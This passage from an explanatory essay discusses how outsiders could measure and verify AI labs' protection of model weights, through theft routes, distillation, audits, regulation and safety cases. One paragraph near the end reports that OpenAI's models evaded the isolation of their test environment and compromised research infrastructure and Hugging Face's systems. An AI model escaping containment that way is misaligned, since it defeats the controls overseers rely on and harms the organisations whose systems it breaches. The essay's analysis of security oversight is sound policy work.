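The controls that protect weights may do little to protect insights. If a limit on transfer speed makes a one-terabyte model take nine days to copy out, a one-megabyte document explaining how to train it still takes less than a second, and a researcher can carry the main idea out in their head. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as careless conversations and recruiting spies, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. The main defence is to limit how many people know the whole method, which slows research. The two assets also overlap, since someone who steals the weights can learn some of the techniques from them.

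A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the lab's systems, through distillation (training on the model's answers). In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this to American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The US agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi-K3.

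Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made a similar accusation in April. The agencies went further and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They inferred this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but those can't show how good the companies' models would have been without the campaigns.

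Distillation is hard to spot because each account can look like an ordinary customer's. In February, Anthropic said Chinese labs had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a US website on law and national security. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account. The agencies advise companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

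RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors, but a lab that defines theft as copying the files can leave it out. Larkfield could then keep a perfect record on theft even if a rival used distillation to reproduce much of what Larkfield's model can do.

Other people's access to a model can also be a weak point. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model. A handful of people in a private online forum got access to it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed source. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's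 past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

If the report is accurate, two suppliers contributed to the breach. Anthropic had chosen about 40 companies to test the model, but a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have the model, but the only evidence he gave was that a random online group had got in.

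Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which it couldn't do to someone with a stolen copy. But the group reportedly used the model for two weeks, which might be long enough for an attacker planning a single operation. If the percentage covered only theft of the weights, those two weeks would count as a success.

Even "the weights" may be too broad a category. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that labs keep internal versions of their models, including some without safeguards and some they deliberately trained to misbehave for research. It proposes stricter security for any internal model that is more dangerous than the lab's best public one. An average over all of a lab's models would not show whether the most dangerous ones had that protection.

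### When the score becomes the target

Once a score affects a lab's insurance premiums, contracts or reputation, the lab has a reason to raise the score in the easiest way it can. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. The OECD warns that composite indicators can lead to bad policy if they ignore hard-to-measure aspects of performance. For a lab, these include its exposure to bribery, leaks in conversation and undiscovered flaws.

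The formula influences how a lab spends its security budget. Suppose Larkfield scores 90 for software, 90 for networks, 20 for staff, 70 for buildings and 80 for suppliers, and its security chief is considering two projects. New badges and better paperwork would raise the buildings score to 95 and cost $200,000. Two-person approval would raise the staff score to 45 but slow research, at a cost of $5 million.

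| Formula | Now | After the badges | After two-person approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 62 | 66 | 73 |
| Minimum | 20 | 20 | 45 |

If Larkfield publishes the average, the badges and two-person approval each raise it by five points, but the badges cost a twenty-fifth as much. To choose two-person approval, the chief would have to defend spending an extra $4.8 million for no visible benefit. The chief would have a much better argument for it if Larkfield published the minimum.

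A lab can also manipulate the minimum score. If Larkfield persuades the assessor to merge staff and buildings into one area and average their scores, its lowest score rises from 20 to 45 without any new controls. Pass marks create a similar incentive. When the payment card industry adopted CVSS in 2007, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A merchant with a flaw at 4.1 could repair it or try to persuade the assessor that one of the answers behind the score was too harsh.

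Targets can still do some good, because many organisations put off dull repairs until somebody counts them. The OECD also lists accountability among the advantages of composite scores. Targets are most dangerous when a lab can raise its score much more easily than it can reduce the risk, for example when the score gives credit for policy documents, which are easier to fake than a wall that keeps thieves out.

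### Larkfield as a table

Larkfield's chief executive could give the committee a table instead of saying "90% secure". Each row would have an asset, an attacker, a period, and an estimate of the chance that the defences will hold if that attacker targets the asset in that period.

| Asset | Attacker | Period | Chance of holding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gang with $1 million | 12 months | 85–97% | Medium: two long tests failed |
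| Weights | Engineer who already has access | 12 months | 30–70% | Medium: one person can copy them alone |
| Weights | State operation with $10 million | 12 months | 10–40% | Low: experts' judgement only |
| Algorithmic insights | State operation with $10 million | 12 months | 5–30% | Low: nobody has tested this |
| The model's abilities | Rival with 20,000 fake accounts | 3 months | 20–60% | Low: undetected accounts are unknown |
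| Use of an unreleased model | Outsider with a supplier's login | 3 months | 70–95% | Low: few suppliers inspected |

The committee can now see that Larkfield is fairly well prepared for criminals and badly prepared for spies, and that one engineer is a bigger danger to the weights than a gang. It can also ask about a particular row. The periods are shorter where the threat changes quickly, so a three-month figure is not directly comparable with a twelve-month one.

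These figures are still estimates, and the table gives readers six ranges to argue about instead of one number. The table also makes labs harder to rank. If Larkfield is better against gangs and Ashdown is better against states, the committee has to decide which matters more. If two labs were equally likely to lead in each row, and the rows were independent, one of them would lead in all six only about 3% of the time. Good security in one row probably goes with good security in others, so one lab would lead in every row more often than that, but the overlapping ranges would leave many comparisons undecided.

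Some users have to reduce the table to one number. An insurer has to charge one premium, so it will estimate how likely each attacker is to try, multiply that by the expected loss and add up the rows. That is reasonable, because the insurer knows which losses it covers and pays for its own mistakes. A journalist has less reason to combine the rows but could easily average the midpoints of the ranges and report that Larkfield is 51% secure.

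The table would also help thieves, since it shows which row is weakest. Larkfield might give the full version only to its regulator and publish broader ranges. That would protect the company, but the public would have to trust whoever had seen the full version.

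## How outsiders could check the number

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a skilled state operation. Within two days, the story also appeared in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) and the Israeli site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). All three repeated the Financial Times report, so they added no new evidence. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report.

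Faisal attributes the rating to two unnamed people "familiar with the matter". Two former US officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said that neither was "even fully" at SL3, but readers can't tell what she examined. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that somebody should require them to, which is little evidence of what level they are at.

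Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This objection concerns how the reviewers reached their rating, and in Faisal's account, Anthropic didn't claim to be at a higher level.

The objection would matter more if the reviewers had given Anthropic a good rating. To show that a lab is at SL3, a reviewer has to check its defences against every route a gang or an insider might use. One serious gap is enough to show that the lab isn't at SL3, and outsiders can sometimes find one by reading what the company publishes. Anthropic's August risk report describes sophisticated insiders as out of scope for its current safeguards, while RAND's OC3 class includes insiders. That supports Rosen's "not even fully", and outsiders can see it without inspecting Anthropic's systems. It isn't conclusive,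 because a company may be able to stop attackers it doesn't promise to stop.

OpenAI hasn't said which class of attacker it expects to stop, so outsiders have less to check. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, used Claude to break into OpenAI in September. That is worrying, but a break-in that doesn't reach the weights doesn't establish a security level.

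Inside access could have raised or lowered the ratings. The reviewers might have found defences that Anthropic doesn't publicise, or an old administrator account with access to every system.

The meaning of "just below SL3" is also unclear. RAND's scale has nothing between SL2 and SL3, so a lab that falls short of SL3 is at SL2 at best, and RAND's definition of SL2 doesn't cover gangs or insiders. The reviewers may have meant that the labs had most of the controls on RAND's SL3 list. To check the rating, an outsider would first have to ask whether it referred to those controls or to the attackers a lab could stop.

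### Proof that would help a thief

A lab that disagrees with a rating can't easily prove it wrong, because a thief could use the best evidence to decide whom to bribe. That evidence would include network diagrams, the names of everyone with access to the weights, and the red team's full report.

Suppose Larkfield announces that an alarm goes off whenever anyone sends more than 50 gigabytes out of the building in a day. The announcement is good evidence that the company watches its outgoing data. But a thief who read it could send 49 gigabytes a day and get a one-terabyte model out in three weeks without setting off the alarm.

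Secrecy also protects careless labs. A lab would tell a parliamentary committee "we can't discuss that for security reasons" whether its defences were excellent or nonexistent, so the committee learns nothing from the answer. This weakens the incentive to spend money on security. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. These measures could slow the development of new models. Customers can see when a lab falls behind because of them, but can't see that its security has improved.

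An independent auditor checks a company's accounts by examining its confidential records, then publishes a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI labs. The auditors would check a lab's claims about safety and security, including the risk of model theft, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and one works for UL Solutions, which tests safes. These organisations could gain business from the proposal, but they also know better than most what an outside evaluator can find out.

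### Four levels of assurance

Assurance means the grounds for believing a claim. Brundage and colleagues divide it into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an audit depends on the company's honesty.

| Level | Reliance on the company's word | What the auditors can assess | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy: the company supplies much of the information | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it is the best current practice |
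| AAL-2 | Less: auditors see more confidential information | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | Less again: auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of systems, processes and risks, but they can't rule out serious deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Least: the findings hold up even if the company tries to deceive | The same range, with serious deception ruled out | Not yet |

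Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

Deception is a particularly difficult problem with model weights because files are easy to copy. Larkfield could show its auditors a heavily guarded copy of the weights and not mention another copy on a research server. The omission might not be deliberate, since the managers may have forgotten that the second copy exists. To rule this out, the auditors would have to establish that no other copy exists anywhere, which is much harder than inspecting the one they were shown.

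A high assurance level doesn't mean high security, since an AAL-2 audit could provide strong evidence that a lab's defences are terrible. Suppose Larkfield claims to be at SL4 and no outsider has checked, while an AAL-2 audit puts its rival Ashdown at SL3. Larkfield may have the better defences, but the committee has more reason to trust Ashdown's rating.

Passing a deeper audit can make a lab's security claim much more credible. Suppose half of the labs that claim SL3 have really reached it. A quick audit passes 95% of the labs that have reached SL3, but also 60% of those that haven't. If a lab passes, the chance that its claim is true rises from 50% to 61%. A deeper audit that wrongly passes only 10% of the labs that haven't reached SL3 would raise that chance to 90%, even though the lab's defences are the same.

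The ratings in the Financial Times did not include an assurance level, which would have been more informative than the words "at or just below". Brundage and colleagues define an audit as requiring deep access to non-public information. If RAND had no such access, its work was not an audit by that definition, and Anthropic could improve on it by giving an auditor that access.

### Who pays the auditor

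The company being audited usually pays the auditor. An auditor with five AI labs as clients, each paying the same fee, would lose a fifth of its income if one left, so it has a reason to be lenient. A lab can also ask several auditors how they would approach the job and hire the least demanding.

An experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things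 together, it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment alone.

A government could copy most of this for AI by charging every lab a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Rechecking would be harder, because a second team can't repeat an audit of an AI lab as quickly as it can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. There are also very few labs and probably not many people who understand both AI data centres and espionage, so random assignment might mean choosing between two firms.

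Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the labs, and they want standard contract terms that stop a lab from shopping around for auditors. They also call for waiting periods when people move between labs and auditors. They say only that alternative ways of paying auditors urgently need to be explored. Waiting periods would make auditors more independent but worsen the shortage of experts, since many of the best candidates will have worked at a lab recently.

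An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one fails. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as management periodically, return after a major event such as a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. A certificate with a fixed expiry date is simpler, but Larkfield could pass in March, open a new data centre in April and keep displaying the certificate for a year.

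### Following one claim

Suppose Larkfield has finally introduced two-person approval, and its chief executive tells the committee that "no single employee can copy the weights". That claim is much more specific than "90% secure", and an auditor can check it.

The auditor begins with the documents, which show what Larkfield intended. Its policy requires two engineers to approve any copying of "production weights", meaning the finished model. The policy doesn't mention checkpoints, the copies that the company saves during training in case a computer fails. This is a gap, because a thief could use a checkpoint from the last week of training almost as well as the finished model.

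Next the auditor interviews engineers one at a time, without their managers. One explains that when a server breaks at three in the morning, the person on call uses an emergency account that doesn't require a second approval, because nobody else is awake to give it. Interviews are good at finding unwritten practices like this, but they depend on people being honest, and an engineer who planned to steal the weights is unlikely to reveal the best way to do it.

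The auditor then checks the settings on the servers. The approval rule is switched on at both data centres, as the policy requires, but four administrators can edit it. Any of them could turn it off, copy the weights and turn it back on, so the chief executive's claim is false for at least four people, plus whoever is on call.

The auditor then checks the logs to find out whether anyone has used these gaps. Larkfield recorded 20,000 accesses to the weights last year, and the auditor picks 300 at random. If 1% of accesses had lacked a second approval, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.99 to the power of 300). Sampling is therefore a good way to detect sloppiness, but it would probably miss a theft, because a single improper copy has only a 1.5% chance of being among the 300.

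A program can check all 20,000 entries instead, and it may find other problems. For example, if many of the second approvals came within three seconds of the request, the second engineer was probably clicking "yes" without reading. But an administrator who can edit the rule may also be able to delete the record of the edit, so the auditor needs a separate record that administrators can't change, such as the network equipment's count of how much data left the building.

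Larkfield closes the gaps, and the auditor arranges a live test. The auditor has a dummy file as large as the model placed in the same storage as the weights, then asks an administrator, the engineer on call and a data-centre technician to each try to copy it, working alone. The security staff aren't warned. All three attempts fail. This is stronger evidence than failures by three randomly chosen employees would be, because these three people had the best chance of succeeding.

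The auditor can now sign a statement:

> On June 12, 2026, we found no way for a single Larkfield employee to copy the finished weights or the checkpoints from either data centre. We did not examine the cloud company that stores the backups. This finding lapses if Larkfield adds a storage site or changes who can edit the approval rule.

This statement is narrower than what the chief executive said, and it doesn't give the chance of theft. Two employees could still work together, or one could trick the other into approving a request. But it does give a forecaster a reason to lower the estimated chance of theft by a lone insider.

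If this claim took two auditors three weeks, forty similar claims would take 240 person-weeks, or about six months for a team of ten. An audit of a whole lab therefore has to concentrate on a few claims. The auditor should choose them, because the lab will suggest the ones it expects to pass.

### What to publish and what to withhold

A lab can reasonably publish details of a defence that still works when the thief knows about it, such as two-person approval. An alarm that goes off at 50 gigabytes a day mostly fails this test, because a thief who knows the limit can stay under it. Cryptographers have applied a similar rule since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

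On that basis, Larkfield could divide its audit like this:

| Public | Regulator only |
|---|---|
| The claim, the attackers it covers and the period | Estimates for each route to the weights |
| The auditor's name, fee and assurance level | Names of the people who have access |
| The date, what the auditor didn't examine and when the finding lapses | Network diagrams and alarm settings |
| How many serious gaps the auditor found, and how many are overdue for repair | What the gaps are |
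| Whether a red team reached the weights | How it got there |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, publishing the number of overdue repairs might tell a thief something, but it wouldn't show where the gaps are, and it would put pressure on Larkfield to repair them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division, in which the public gets a summary or redacted report and the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full version. They suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, at the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse records too sensitive for the auditors to read, although the auditors would then have to trust the AI system.

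The regulator's files would be an attractive target for hackers. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people, which included details that a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. If a regulator held full audits of five labs, a single breach could show an attacker how to reach the weights at all five. It would be safer to leave the most detailed evidence at the labs and have inspectors read it there.

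### Four ways to oversee a lab

Somebody has to decide which labs need an audit and what happens to those that fail. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then sketched three schemes for AI and compared them with voluntary cooperation.

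| Approach | Who checks | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law that covers all high-risk developers | Government inspectors and hackers | High | High | High |
| Condition of selling to the federal government | Accredited assessors whom the lab chooses | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
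| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the labs themselves | Low | Low | Low |

These grades are RAND's judgements about schemes that don't exist yet, so they are reasoned predictions, not results.

The legal approach is the most detailed. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would need a security plan aimed at stopping state attackers. Inspectors would visit, interview staff and compare the plan with what they saw. Red teams from the NSA or CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could attack the lab, and employees could report violations confidentially. These measures would cover most steps in the audit of Larkfield's claim. The fixed controls could roughly match SL3, and the results labs must achieve could roughly match SL3 and SL4, so even RAND's strictest scheme wouldn't require SL5.

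Its fines might not deter a large lab for long. In RAND's example, a critical violation costs $10 million at first and another $5 million a day until the company fixes it, with total fines capped at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2%. If Larkfield has revenue of $1 billion, it would reach that $20 million cap after two days and owe nothing more for further delay. The power to halt the training of new models would worry Larkfield much more. But Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries seldom use their harshest penalties and usually give companies a deadline to fix the problem. Their AI scheme would allow 30 days to fix a critical failure, which is a long time to leave open a hole that an intelligence service might find.

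The procurement approach would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. A lab would hire an accredited assessor and, if it passed, receive an authorisation for a period such as two years, subject to continuous monitoring. One advantage is that FedRAMP already works with some of the labs' cloud providers. But the lab would choose its own assessor, and it could leave the scheme if it decided federal contracts weren't worth the trouble.

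An industry group could list certified labs in a public register and expel those that fell short. Labs know their systems best, and they might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But Mitch and colleagues point out that comparable industry schemes, including the one for payment cards, ultimately depend on powers that governments have authorised. An AI group would have no such powers, and a lab that expected to fail could decline to join.

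Of the four approaches, only the legal one looks adequate for checking a claim about state attackers. A private auditor can verify approval rules and read logs, but it doesn't have the NSA's knowledge of how foreign services operate. Rosen made a related point when she called for the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The other three approaches are better suited to checking protection against criminals, where more of the evidence is public.

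### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Companies must update the framework at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

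California's SB 53 doesn't set a security level or require an outside audit of the defences. Larkfield could comply by accurately describing mediocre protection. The law firm ZwillGen explains that when Larkfield releases a new model, it has to disclose whether third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, so it could comply by disclosing that none did. The legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

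Developers may also redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Almost any useful detail about weight security could qualify. As enacted, the law requires a company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions. A company can be fined for making a false statement about following its framework.

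*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the theory behind this. California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. On weight security, the state has so far done more to trust companies than to verify their claims.

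The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

Under the code, a company sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to how RAND defines a level, although the code gives no probabilities. The company must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. It must also test its defences, but it needs independent security reviews only where necessary, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement. The EU's AI Office receives much fuller documents than the public, who may see only a summary.

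The rules differ most in what they require after a theft. The EU code gives a company five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the theft of weights. RAND's proposed American law would allow 72 hours. SB 53, as enacted, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy copied Larkfield's weights and used them quietly, Larkfield would not have to report it under SB 53. This makes any no-theft percentage harder to check, because a lab could know about a theft that never appears in the public record.

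OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to support independent assessments and to require developers to secure the systems they control. These proposals are welcome, but OpenAI could already invite an outside auditor without a new law.

### Arguments instead of scores

An auditor could deliver a safety case instead of a score or a pass. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. OpenAI introduced them for its models in its November 2026 policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure, with eight claims about the danger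 that its models will act against human wishes.

A safety case for Larkfield's weights might start with the claim that a gang with $1 million has at most a 10% chance of stealing them in the next year. Five narrower claims would support it:

- Every copy of the weights is in one of two data centres (the auditor searched for others).
- No single employee can copy them (the auditor's signed statement).
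- Copying them over the network takes at least nine days (a timed transfer of a dummy file).
- The security staff would notice within three days (four surprise drills).
- No other route gives a gang a better chance (the judgement of six experts).

The committee can see that the last claim has the weakest support and ask about it. If Larkfield had reported the same evidence only as a score of 88%, the committee could not have told which part of the score came from the experts' guess and which from the timed transfer.

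A safety case also makes it easier to see the consequences of a change. If thieves learn to compress the weights sixteenfold, stealing them takes 14 hours instead of nine days, and a security team that needs three days to notice will be too late. Two of the five claims together no longer show that Larkfield would stop the theft, so it has to lower its transfer limit or catch intruders faster. Its score on a checklist wouldn't change, because it would still have a transfer limit and an alarm.

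In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got around controls that should have isolated them during internal tests, then compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A safety case would include "the test environment isolates the model" as a supporting claim. Once that claim had failed, staff could look up every conclusion that depended on it.

Safety cases also have weaknesses. If Larkfield needs all five claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is only 77%. A reader who finds every step convincing may therefore still be too confident in the conclusion. The people who write a safety case also usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles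 Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Larkfield could reduce this danger by paying a second team to attack the argument, as a red team attacks the servers. The team might look for a third data centre, or ask why the four drills were all held on weekdays. Larkfield would have to keep most of the case confidential, for the same reasons it keeps the audit confidential, but it could publish the main claim, the list of assumptions and the objections the second team couldn't resolve.
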